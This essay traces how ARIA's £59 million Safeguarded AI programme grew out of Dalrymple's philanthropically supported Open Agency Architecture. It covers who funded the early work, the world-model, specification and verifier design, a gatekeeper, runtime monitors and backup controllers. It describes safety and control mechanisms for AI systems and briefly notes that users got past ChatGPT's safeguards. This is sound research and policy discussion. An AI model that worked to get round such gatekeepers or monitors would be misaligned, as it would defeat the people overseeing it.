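# How public funders take up AI safety agendas started by philanthropy: the case of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

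## What does it mean for a public funder to take up an agenda that philanthropy started?

A research agenda in AI safety is a proposal for how people might keep AI systems from doing harm, together with the problems they would have to solve for it to work. Some agendas began outside government, in online forums and small nonprofits, and private donors paid for the first people, papers and plans, a stage called philanthropic incubation. Public bodies later began to fund some of these agendas, including guaranteed-safe AI, which requires a mathematical proof that an AI system's outputs are safe. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a programme on it called Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

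### Why donors pay first

The usual argument for donors going first is that foundations can take long-term risks because they answer to neither voters nor customers. Rob Reich, who calls this the discovery argument in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, acknowledges that the same lack of accountability is a common complaint against foundations. An elected official who puts public money into a long shot may lose office when it fails, and a company has to show results to stay in business. A foundation faces neither risk, so it can pay for an experiment whose benefits, if any, arrive decades later. Reich was writing about social policy, such as preschools and school finance, but his reasoning does not depend on the field.

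Philanthropy also helps new research by funding it quickly. Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023), in *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership*, drew on more than thirty interviews with university heads, former officials and foundation staff, and concluded that donors make American research more tolerant of risk. In a later article, *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation* (2025), they explain that small sums given quickly and without elaborate review let researchers explore an idea long before it could survive peer review, in which experts score competing proposals. A very young field is at a disadvantage in peer review because it has few recognised experts and no track record for them to score. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, now one of the most cited surveys in astronomy, began with $8 million from a private foundation.

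It is less clear how often donors behave like this. Those who compare donors' giving to venture capital tend to speak for donors, as does Marc Kastner, president of the Science Philanthropy Alliance. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2013) examined whether gifts fill gaps or add to already well-funded fields. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, filled a gap when he helped to pay for an array of telescopes to search for signals from other civilisations. David Koch's $100 million for cancer research at MIT went to a field with very high government and industry support. Murray found that gifts were concentrated in applied medical research and a small number of universities, a pattern closer to Koch's gift than to Allen's. A Northeastern University team that used electronic tax forms has also cast doubt on the idea that donors are nimble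 and agencies cautious, according to *Philanthropy May Play an Even Bigger Role in Science Funding*.

Reich shares this doubt, citing foundation insiders who found their own institutions risk-averse. He offers the discovery argument as a standard for judging foundations. The fact that donors paid first therefore doesn't show that an idea was bold or that no public body would have funded it.

### Why they want the state to follow

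Reich argues that a donor who backs something early should hope to stop paying for it. One reason is that a government can spend much more than any single donor. Conn and colleagues estimate that in 2022 the US federal government put $53.6 billion into basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutes. Philanthropy, including income from old endowments, provided $22.4 billion, spread across many donors. When federal science budgets came under threat in 2025, a respondent in *What Can Science Philanthropy Do?* thought it impossible for donors to fill the gap.

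Duration is a less clear case, because Reich thinks foundations have a longer horizon than governments. A foundation can wait a long time for a result, but he thinks it should not aim to sustain its successes forever. A public budget can turn an experiment into a permanent service.

The remaining reason is legitimacy. Reich describes a privately funded project as an audition for a place among the responsibilities that voters control. This argument has some force for AI safety, because somebody has to decide how much risk from an AI system is acceptable, and a rich donor has no special claim to make that decision.

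### Adoption, hand-off and four routes

Adoption happens when a public funder begins to pay for an agenda, whether or not private donors step back. A hand-off is an adoption after which the public funder carries the main cost and private donors can withdraw. Andrew Carnegie's public libraries, Reich's main example, went through both. Carnegie paid for buildings on condition that each town adopt its library by contributing a modest amount of public money, usually 10 per cent a year. He helped to create more than 1,500 libraries this way between 1911 and 1917. His grants stopped soon afterwards, and the hand-off came when municipalities met their citizens' demands to take over the full cost. By contrast, government and donors have both kept paying for the Sloan survey for over 25 years.

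A public funder can adopt an agenda in at least four ways:

- It can hire the agenda's author, as ARIA did when it made David "davidad" Dalrymple, who had proposed an early version of guaranteed-safe AI in 2022, one of its programme directors.
- It can co-fund a call for proposals, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) did in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.
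- It can make a direct grant to an organisation: NSF grants paid part of the running costs of the observatory that housed Allen's telescopes, until federal funders cut the array's money and Allen stepped in again, as Murray recounts.
- Its officials can write a new call of their own, as with AI FORGE, a forum for university research that three US agencies planned in 2026, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI.

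These differ in how much of the original plan the public funder keeps. A funder that hires the plan's author gets the plan and the author's judgement about when to change it. A co-funded call gives donors some say over the topic, but applicants decide what to propose. Officials who write their own call can keep the subject and drop the plan altogether, in which case it may be hard to tell whether they adopted the agenda or chose the same subject by coincidence. In all four, the public funder can also stop paying after it has begun, as the telescope case shows.

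### Two kinds of public funder

A programme-led funder is a public agency in which a named director with a fixed term designs a programme, picks the projects and can redirect or stop them. ARIA is one, and the American models are DARPA, the defence research agency, and ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy. A grant agency, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) or the research councils of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), chooses among applicants mainly on the scores of expert reviewers.

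| | Programme-led funder | Grant agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The director, who publishes a statement of what the programme bets on | Applicants, within the bounds of a call |
| Who selects? | The director | Officials, guided mainly by reviewers' scores |
| Who can stop a project? | The director, in mid-course | The agency, though seldom on scientific grounds before the grant ends |
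| How long does the money last? | Until the programme's fixed end | For the term of each grant, after which researchers can compete again if there is a call to enter |

In practice, a grant agency is not always the more permanent home for an agenda. NSF's safety call had only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, according to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (May 2026). Directors can also stop planned work, and ARIA has already called off a planned round of funding for applications while letting existing projects run to their end. Researchers have studied whether directors or reviewers are better at choosing risky research.

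ARIA is Britain's attempt at a programme-led public funder. Parliament created it by an Act of 2022, with DARPA as the model, and it opened in January 2023 with £800 million of public money for speculative research. It operates separately from UKRI and with unusual freedom from outside control. One of its tests for a programme, as Ammann restates it, is that the goal would be unlikely to be achieved without ARIA. This test is especially relevant to an agenda that already had private backers.

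### What guaranteed-safe AI promises

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that current testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative guarantee, which they build from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

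A neural network could control batteries on a power grid. Grid balancing was one of the examples ARIA (2024) gave when it launched the programme. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls whenever demand exceeds generation.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. In a very simple version, the electricity grid's frequency falls at a rate of 50 × *P* / (2 × *H* × *S*) hertz per second, where *P* is the shortfall in power, *S* is the capacity of the running generators, and *H*, in seconds, measures the energy stored in their spinning parts. If *S* is 30 gigawatts, *H* is 4 seconds and a one-gigawatt power station fails, the frequency falls by about 0.21 hertz per second.

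The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable. Here it might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz after the loss of any one power station of up to a gigawatt.

The verifier takes the controller, the model and the specification, and produces a proof that others can check. Suppose the proof shows that, in every case the model allows, the controller brings in enough battery power to cover the loss within two seconds. By then the frequency has fallen by at most 0.42 hertz, to no lower than 49.58 hertz, so the specification holds. These numbers are invented and a real model would have many more terms, but the argument would have the same structure.

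Nobody could write such a proof by hand for a real neural controller, and a direct proof may be infeasible by any method. Ammann hopes to use certificates instead, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which can be thought of as assigning a height to every state of the grid. If the controller never lets the grid move uphill, and every unsafe state lies above the starting point, the grid can never reach an unsafe state. An AI system can search for the certificate, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it. Where even this fails, Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of a breach. In ARIA's first plan, a "gatekeeper" would let an AI act only when its action came with a guarantee.

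The proof covers the controller's behaviour in the model. Whether the real grid stays within its limits also depends on how well the model fits it. If wind farms have replaced some of the heavy turbines and *H* is really 2 seconds, the same failure makes the frequency fall by 0.42 hertz every second. It reaches 49.17 hertz before the batteries respond, which is outside the grid's limits even though every step of the proof was correct.

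Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to adjust confidence in a safety proof for possible errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then confidence in a controller proved safe over *n* steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, this lower bound is about 92 per cent over a day and 7.5 per cent over thirty days. Actual safety may be higher, since a wrong model need not lead to a breach. But the bound falls quickly, and calculating it requires a credible estimate of ε.

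The specification can also fail. The one above would allow a controller to hold the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital. Ammann accepts that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She also wants a monitor that compares the real system's behaviour with the model, and a backup controller. If the grid's frequency fell faster than the model allows, the monitor would detect it and a cruder, more cautious controller would take over.

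One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks testing avoids such assumptions. They also suggest that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, and so be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI might act effectively on a model of the world that no person could write down or audit, and the scheme works best with models that people can inspect. The grid is a favourable example because its physics is well understood. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust specification would need a very detailed world model, and that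 people disagree in some cases about what counts as harm.

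## Where did guaranteed-safe AI come from, and who paid for the early work?

Safeguarded AI grew out of a plan far more ambitious than keeping an electricity grid stable. In December 2022 Dalrymple, writing as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* on LessWrong, an online forum, and warned readers that it was an early draft. He asked how people might build one very powerful AI system to end what he called the acute risk period, the years in which somebody could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. The system would have to do this without causing one itself.

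### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple wanted to separate learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting. His example was MuZero, a game-playing program that plans its moves using a learned model of the game. But he wanted a model that people could read, and they cannot read MuZero's.

AI systems would draft a formal model of the world from existing science, and people would review each change, much as programmers review code. Other AI systems would help people state in the model's language what they wanted to avoid. A learning algorithm would then search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that did well inside the model, and a checker would prove limits on how badly that policy could behave there. Since the parties to the project would want different things, a bargaining program would choose among the candidate policies, and people would review its choice before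 anyone used it.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), a long explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, traces the plan's name to Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model. The resulting system would resemble an international organisation, or agency, more than a single agent. Its policies would have time limits. A narrow policy would learn to shut down because its reward would turn negative if it ran past its limit. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example of a limit for the policy at the top, whereas Dalrymple had suggested it might be decades.

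### Kosoy's theory

A readable model of the whole world is certain to be wrong somewhere. Dalrymple drew on infra-Bayesianism to deal with this, though Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed the theory for a different purpose. Kosoy, who was a research associate at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when Filan (2021) interviewed her about it, wanted to repair a weakness in the theory of learning agents. An ordinary Bayesian agent divides its belief among a list of hypotheses. The standard guarantees for such an agent assume that the truth is on the list, but the real world is too complicated for that assumption to hold. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's username) and Vanessa, builds on "imprecise probability", in which an agent may hold a set of probability distributions without assigning a probability to each one.

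In its simplest form, the agent judges each policy π by its worst expected result over the set *C*, and picks the policy for which that worst result is best:

max over π of [ min over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*(*U* | π) ]

Here *U* measures how good the outcome is. In the earlier grid controller example, the proof relied on a wrong value of *H*, the measure of stored energy. Suppose instead that engineers know a power station fails on one day in a thousand, but know only that *H* lies between 2 and 4 seconds. The set *C* then contains a model for every value in that range. With a controller that takes two seconds to respond, a failure breaches the 49.5-hertz limit whenever *H* is below about 3.3, so the best provable upper bound on the daily chance of a breach is one in a thousand. A controller that responds in one second keeps the frequency above 49.5 hertz for every *H* in the range, and passes.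 The engineers did not have to put a probability on *H*, but they had to choose a range that contained its true value, and the theory cannot supply that range.

Dalrymple took only part of Kosoy's work, mainly these sets of distributions, and he noted that mathematicians including Choquet, Dempster and Shafer had developed variants of the idea under other names. He declined to use infra-Bayesian physicalism, a further theory about agents that belong to the world they reason about, because he expected policies built on it to fail conservative safety tests. Kosoy was pursuing her own long-term programme, the Learning-Theoretic Agenda, to which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* assigns her theory.

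### What had to be true

One of Dalrymple's main assumptions, which he called the *scientific sufficiency hypothesis*, is that people can train a purely descriptive model of the world that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of people can fully understand it, as scientists understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie explain that the model could stop at quantum chemistry and leave out deeper physics, because a system cautious enough to pass the checks would not interfere with particle accelerators. Dalrymple expected the work to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. But Kolly and Segerie knew of nobody who had run an infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and the model would need a new formal language able to combine, for example, differential equations with random processes that move in steps. Kosoy also told them that only three people fully understood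 her theory, although many experts are supposed to check the model.

The *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* concerns what the system must not do. Dalrymple supposed that people could list features of possible futures, each measuring some kind of violation, such that humanity would very probably survive if all of them stayed near zero. This would require much less than a full account of human values. Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. He hoped to define most violations as crossings of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. That definition would cover violence and pandemics, but it probably would not allow the system to cure cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

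The *model-checking feasibility hypothesis* is that a formally verified program could prove limits on a policy's behaviour soon enough to be useful. One method Dalrymple had in mind is branch and bound. The checker takes a range of starting conditions, say every level of demand on a winter evening, and calculates a frequency that the grid cannot fall below from any starting point in that range. If the figure is above 49.5 hertz, the whole range is safe. If not, the checker splits the range in two and tries again, because smaller ranges allow tighter estimates. An AI can suggest where to split. As with certificates, nobody has to trust the AI, because a bad suggestion only wastes computing time. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but for agents that learn by trial and error they still worked only in simple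 environments.

He added the assumption that designers could train capable agents to respect time limits. If any of these assumptions failed, he argued, people would find out before they deployed anything, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right for model checking, where failure means that no proof is found, but it is much less obvious for scientific sufficiency. A world model can omit something important and still pass every test its reviewers think of, so a proof can be found despite the omission.

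### Early objections

Objections came quickly, many from sympathisers. Dalrymple had once criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also hoped for provably beneficial AI, arguing that no formal model can prove anything about the real world. He now thought good enough models were plausible, though probably only if they represented uncertainty with sets of distributions. Another commenter doubted that people could judge a formal specification at all, since they struggle with statements a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple replied that Google's programmers had reviewed all the billions of lines of its code, and that laws had reduced harm by setting increasingly formal limits. The comparison with code is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer can run a program to see what it does, but a flaw in a definition of existential safety might be discovered only when it causes a catastrophe.

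Nearly everyone worried about how much the plan would take to carry out. Kolly and Segerie thought that the major AI developers would have to agree to stop building ever larger models for at least a year. Dalrymple replied that developers and governments would be more willing to join a coalition if they could see how it would share control of the result. He admitted that this would work only if they already believed that winning a race might still end in disaster.

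The plan also depended on AI systems close to human-level generality, because nobody could write such a world model without them. Kolly and Segerie hoped for a period in which AI systems would be nearly general but not yet too dangerous. But they also thought the plan needed systems more capable than those able to publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They thought AI could start improving itself at roughly the point when it could publish there. If they were right about both, the systems the plan needed would arrive after the danger had begun. They conceded that OpenAI's rival plan, to have AI systems do alignment research, might be more realistic.

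Finally, the plan had many parts, and all of them had to work. Kolly and Segerie replied by pointing to the International Space Station and to aircraft models that have never had a severe accident. But aircraft makers learned from decades of crashes, while the Open Agency Architecture was meant for a situation in which one failure could leave no chance to try again. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Kolly and Segerie quote, doubted that the technical hopes would work out but thought the plan might be feasible if they did.

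### A smaller version, and a body to house it

One commenter had told Dalrymple to begin with worlds much simpler than the real one, and he agreed. In May 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple and Segerie, published a roadmap for a prototype at the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit concerned with public input into AI. They accepted that some developers would find the full architecture too expensive and take a riskier path, but hoped a working example would help persuade those developers not to.

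The prototype would help institutions to make decisions such as dividing a town's budget. If *X* is a set of proposals and *b* the money available, an option is any function *f* that gives each proposal an amount *f*(*i*) of zero or more, with the total no greater than *b*. In the simplest version a panel of experts would write down what they expected each option to lead to, and this would be the world model. Residents would say what they cared about and how much. A program would then look for the Nash bargaining solution, the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

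(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × …

where *uᵢ* is what party *i* gets from the option and *dᵢ* is what it could expect if the parties drew lots and the winner decided alone. An option that leaves anyone with no gain scores zero, however much the others like it. Dalrymple had already written code for two parties.

This was a sensible way to get early users. It would have tested the machinery for reaching agreement but not much of the case for safety, because Turan and colleagues left simulation and most model checking to parallel projects. Kolly and Segerie had suggested a more direct trial, an infra-Bayesian version of the video game Super Mario. In a later review, one of the pair wrote that nobody had built it and gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such agendas to policymakers. A reader who had studied under Kosoy replied that neither of them could guess what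 an infra-Bayesian Super Mario meant.

Dalrymple's own timetable, printed with their explanation, began with academic projects in 2023 and then moved to projects inside AI companies. It required formal commitments from those companies by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium by 2029. None of its four stages relied on a national research funder, but ARIA hired him within months, in 2023.

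Atlas Computing, formed in October 2023, had a smaller role than some people expected. *Open Agency Architecture*, a LessWrong reference page by Lakin, Leventov and niplav, calls it the organisation intended to house the plan. Atlas's founder, Evan Miyazono, had run the group at Protocol Labs (the company behind the data-storage cryptocurrency Filecoin) that supported Dalrymple while he wrote his first proposal. Miyazono recalls on his personal page that Dalrymple and Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, together suggested he start what became Atlas. But by the time Atlas announced itself in April 2024, ARIA had the research programme. Atlas had two staff and no money from ARIA, and it planned to build tools peripheral to Dalrymple's work, starting with AI to help write formal specifications of software.

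### Who paid

Two employers supported Dalrymple while he developed the architecture. His CV lists a half-time post at Protocol Labs from 2017 to 2023 and a research fellowship from 2021 to 2023 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where his work on metaethics turned into the plan. The CV gives no sums and does not identify the fellowship's funder. Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor in the field, had supported the institute, but the $939,263 grant described in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* was for doctoral students. There is no known grant from Open Philanthropy to Dalrymple himself.

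The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the best records. It recommends grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. Several recommenders each state how much they would value giving more money to each applicant, and an algorithm lets them take turns allocating it. The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. In that respect it is closer to a programme director's judgement than to the averaged scores of peer review. The fund's announcements for late 2022 (*SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*), early 2023 (*SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*) and late 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023)) list funding for several organisations connected to the plan. The late 2023 announcement includes awards from Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn also largely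 funded. Lightspeed's award to the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit, went mostly to learning-theoretic AI research, the field of Kosoy's agenda (EA Forum, *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*).

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topos Institute, which studies the mathematics of combining models | $653,000 in 2022; $69,000 and $70,000 in 2023 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
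| AI Objectives Institute | $492,000 in 2023 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ALTER | $339,900 in 2023 | General support, with $316,900 directed to learning-theoretic AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund; EA Forum |

These awards total about $1.6 million. None was earmarked for the Open Agency Architecture, and all three organisations had other work. The three announcements do not mention Dalrymple or Atlas, although the fund lists most, but not all, of its grants.

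Atlas did get money from the fund, but late. In an email to supporters on 28 February 2024, Miyazono (2024, *Atlas Computing updates*) said that $800,000 in speculation grants, which the fund makes ahead of its main rounds, was still "in-flight". He also reported $15,000 from a group called Banyan Collective and $40,000 from ACX Grants for a workshop on boundaries. ARIA had published its first thesis at the start of that month. Open Collective's public ledger, *Atlas Computing*, shows $805,000 from a donor-advised fund (an account through which donors can give without being named) since April 2024, and $250,000 from Protocol Labs since May. The $805,000 is very probably the fund's grant. The ledger may lag behind the payments, since it dates Banyan's contribution to April although Miyazono had reported it in February. Even so, his email shows that most of the private money for Atlas had not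 arrived when ARIA set out its programme.

It remains unclear whether the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, paid for any of the early work. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund paid $5.36 million to 141 grantees, but this total does not show whether any of them worked on the plan. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* records $100,000 from Open Philanthropy for Atlas, but this funding came only after ARIA's programme had begun.

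### Was it philanthropically incubated?

Philanthropy was only partly responsible for the early work on guaranteed-safe AI. Donors kept several small organisations going where people could discuss the plan, explain it and try to extend it. But the plan itself cost little more than Dalrymple's time, and a technology company, Protocol Labs, paid for at least half of that. Reich's discovery argument leaves little room for companies willing to wait for returns, but Protocol Labs could afford to wait because it had grown rich from a cryptocurrency that Dalrymple had helped to invent.

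Formal verification, the technique at the centre of the plan, had depended on public money for decades. In 2012 DARPA began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether proofs could protect vehicles from hackers. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4, an operating-system kernel from a publicly funded Australian laboratory, whose designers had proved that its code meets its specification. The kernel keeps programs apart, so an intruder in one cannot reach the others unless the system's designers have allowed it.

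DARPA had a separate "red team" of professional hackers attack the vehicles. At the start, they took control of the quadcopter. After the first phase, they had six weeks and the full source code but could not break in. In a later test on the helicopter, they began with control of one part of its computer system but could not break out of that part to interfere with the flight.

Kolly and Segerie explicitly built on this tradition, naming seL4 among the verified systems whose methods the project could scale up. By February 2024 Miyazono had also found people at DARPA and other US agencies who supported using AI to do more verification. But HACMS does not show that Dalrymple's plan would work, because its engineers proved things about code they had written with proof in mind, while he wanted proofs about what a trained neural network would do to the world. This extension developed outside government.

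The name "guaranteed-safe AI" is newer than ARIA's programme. Dalrymple, Skalse and their colleagues published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in May 2024, three months after ARIA's first thesis. By then Dalrymple was already running ARIA's public programme on the subject. The 2023 timetable had called for such a position paper, by many well-known authors, to win over AI companies.

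## How did ARIA turn the idea into a £59 million programme?

ARIA hired Dalrymple before it had a programme for him to run. On the application form for its first programme directors, it began by asking candidates what they would do with up to £50 million to bring about a step-change in human progress. Nearly 400 people applied. On 11 September 2023, ARIA announced the eight it had chosen, including Dalrymple, in *Introducing our Programme Directors*, which gave a starting month for everyone but him.

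ARIA's selectors spent a little over 80 hours reading applications, about 12 minutes on each, and then 66 hours on interviews. That may be enough time to find a capable person with a promising idea, but it is too little to judge whether anyone can model the world well enough for the idea to work. ARIA left that question for later. New directors had to publish their thinking at each stage and ask for criticism before the agency would consider a budget.

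### From beliefs to a budget

A director's first publication is an "opportunity space", ARIA's term for an area where the director expects breakthroughs. The area must be important if the director's beliefs about it are true, neglected relative to its importance, and ready for new people or money. Dalrymple published his, *Mathematics for Safe AI*, on 23 November 2023. Originally titled *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*, it set out three beliefs: future AI could transform or threaten civilisation across the world, testing alone will not be reliable enough to certify it, and people will eventually be able to build auditable models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions of human flourishing.

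That third belief is a version of the scientific sufficiency hypothesis from the forum. It is more ambitious in one respect, because the forum plan needed only a model good enough to end the acute risk period. The link was public, since Dalrymple included Kolly and Segerie's explanation of his "bold plan" in the reading list.

To show that the area was neglected, Dalrymple noted that fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at top AI conferences mention terms related to mathematical proof. This shows that few people were trying, but not why. He acknowledged in the programme thesis that many researchers thought such guarantees impossible or impractical, and if they were right, the neglect was sensible.

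ARIA asked its newsletter readers what its directors had missed. Dalrymple held a first workshop in December 2023, having already drafted a list of mathematical questions for it. The first version of the thesis appeared in early February 2024, fourteen months after his forum post. On 2 February, simeon c told LessWrong readers about it in *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* (2024) and expected Dalrymple to have between £10 million and £50 million to spend over three years. ARIA launched Safeguarded AI as its second programme, with £59 million over four years, according to its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

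### What the three tracks were to deliver

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form:

for every *C* in *I*: P(unsafe outcome | *C*) ≤ *p*

Here *I* is an infinite family of conditions *C* that an AI system might encounter. For an electricity grid, one *C* could be a particular combination of demand, wind and battery charge. Testers can only sample these combinations, but a proof has to cover all of them. In the 2024 thesis, ARIA split the work into three tracks, each addressing a different doubt about whether such guarantees were achievable.

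The tooling track (TA1, which ARIA first called "scaffolding") addressed the doubt that anyone can formally state what safety means in the real world. Its teams would define a language for world models, specifications and proofs, then build software to store models and track changes to them, a proof checker, and interfaces for specialists who are not mathematicians. The language had to let models from different fields work together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for electricity in a grid model.

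The machine-learning track (TA2) was meant to address doubts that a provably safe AI system could compete with an ordinary one. Its researchers would adapt existing AI models, some to draft world models from scientific papers, spreadsheets and engineering drawings, and others to search for proofs. They would also train controllers in a way that let the proofs cover them. By the end, they were to show in simulation a controller that had a verified safety bound and beat uncertified rivals.

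The applications track (TA3) was meant to address doubts about whether anybody would use the result. ARIA expected to fund many small projects first, to find out what customers needed, and then two to four full teams. The aim was for at least one organisation to run a safeguarded system in practice.

Together the tracks would produce the gatekeeper. A grid operator's engineers would describe the grid in the new language, with help from AI assistants of roughly human ability, and colleagues would review every change. The operator would state its safety requirements in the same language. Other AI systems, possibly far more capable than people, would train a controller and look for a proof that it met the requirements. If the checker accepted the proof, the operator could use the controller.

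Proving everything in advance may be too hard, so the thesis also allowed for checks during operation. Before each action, a verifier would have to show that a simpler backup controller could still return the grid to safety afterwards. If it failed to show this in time, the backup would take over immediately. Suppose the backup needs 250 megawatt-hours in the batteries, enough to replace a one-gigawatt power station for fifteen minutes. If the main controller proposed to sell power until only 200 were left, the verifier would reject the proposal, and the backup would start with at least 250 because the verifier had ensured this at the previous step. The same reasoning covers every later step, as long as the system starts safely and the model is right.

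Dalrymple also gave an example of a safety specification:

P(someone is harmed when the AI acts but would not be if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

To evaluate this, a program runs the world model twice, with and without the AI controller, keeping the weather, equipment failures and everything else uncertain the same in both runs. If a storm cuts off a village's power in both runs, the outage doesn't count against the controller. If the controller cuts off a hospital that would otherwise have kept its power, the outage does count, even if it kept the grid's frequency steady. The simple frequency limit in the earlier grid example would have missed this.

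A weakness of the specification itself is that it gives no credit for preventing harm. A controller would fail the test if, in one scenario in 5,000, it saved a city from a blackout but cut off one patient at home who would have been safe had it done nothing. A controller that never does anything would pass. In a later revision, ARIA added references to Joseph Halpern's work on measuring harm and on regret, which would allow finer comparisons. Somebody would still have to choose which comparison to use, and mathematics cannot settle people's disagreements about that choice.

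### Eighteen million pounds for one organisation

The thesis showed the estimated costs of the tooling and machine-learning work only through the sizes of shapes in a diagram. ARIA did announce £3.5 million for its first call, on the theory behind the tooling, and £18 million, or 31 per cent of the programme's budget, for the machine-learning track. That left £37.5 million for the rest of the tooling, for applications and for any other costs.

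ARIA wanted the whole £18 million to go to a single organisation, mainly because it thought success would be dangerous, since a general method for making AI systems meet any specification would also help people whose specifications were harmful. ARIA therefore planned for the research to take place in a secure environment, with strict confidentiality agreements and protection against leaks of the models. Secrets are easier to keep in one organisation than in several. The tooling, by contrast, was to be public by default, with open-source code and open-access papers.

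The other reason was governance. A diverse board would decide what to publish or release, and its only mission would be to ensure that the benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. The thesis had allowed either a new institution or a unit of an existing one, and it hadn't required a non-profit. ARIA (2024) added the non-profit requirement in August, when it asked for expressions of interest. Non-profit status fits the board's mission, since a company's owners might want it to sell something that the board would rather keep private. In its final call, ARIA also required the organisation to set new standards in governance and security.

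No such organisation existed, so ARIA tried to create one. It invited people who might join a founding team to come forward and offered to make introductions. In 2025 it planned to pay up to five teams to spend about three and a half months writing full proposals, and then to choose one. ARIA (2025) set 30 April as the deadline for the first stage and planned to open the second in June.

The plan was risky because the whole track depended on finding one good organisation. In the thesis, Dalrymple listed as an open question whether the UK could attract strong enough people. ARIA also wanted partners to share the cost. The thesis called for an institution with at least one co-funder, and ARIA later described the £18 million as money to "kickstart" the work and asked teams where they would raise more. ARIA therefore planned an adoption rather than a full hand-off for this track, which it later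 cancelled.

### What the thesis kept from the forum

Much of the Open Agency Architecture is recognisable in the ARIA plan, including the readable world model and the proof checker. The plan even kept the bargaining program, as a way for groups with different interests to agree on acceptable risks. ARIA changed the purpose of these components much more than the components themselves.

| | Forum proposal, 2022–23 | ARIA's thesis, 2024 |
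|---|---|---|
| Aim | Use one very powerful AI system to end the acute risk period | Demonstrate a safeguarded system in at least one narrow field |
| World model | Enough of the whole world to prevent a global catastrophe | The parts of the world that matter for one task |
| Users | A coalition of governments and AI developers | Engineers and other specialists, in fields such as energy, telecoms and medicine |
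| Claimed benefit | Humanity survives | Better and more reliable infrastructure, worth billions of pounds, with survival as a longer-term hope |

ARIA requires a programme to have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and the thesis put numbers on them. The final demonstration had to be in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, and each candidate application had to be worth hundreds of millions a year if automated on a large scale. At the launch, ARIA said that balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion over 2022/3. A better controller would save only part of that. A cut of about 1.4 per cent would save £100 million a year, which doesn't seem far-fetched, but ARIA didn't estimate how large a cut to expect.

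The narrower world model is a bigger loss than the change in tone. Dalrymple wanted applications in which scientists already understood the phenomenon, small initial errors would not ruin the prediction, and the difficulty came from the number of components. These are sensible rules for a four-year project, but they exclude the poorly understood parts of the world that the forum plan's model would have had to cover. A safe grid controller would show that the tools work on well-understood systems, but little about whether the wider model is possible.

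ARIA's rules may not explain all of the narrowing. Dalrymple had already agreed with a forum commenter that he should begin with simpler worlds, and the 2023 prototype for town budgets was narrower still. The thesis also removed a weakness of the forum plan, which needed every part to work. Dalrymple thought the programme would be valuable if any one of the three tracks succeeded, and that success in all three would point to a safe route to transformative AI.

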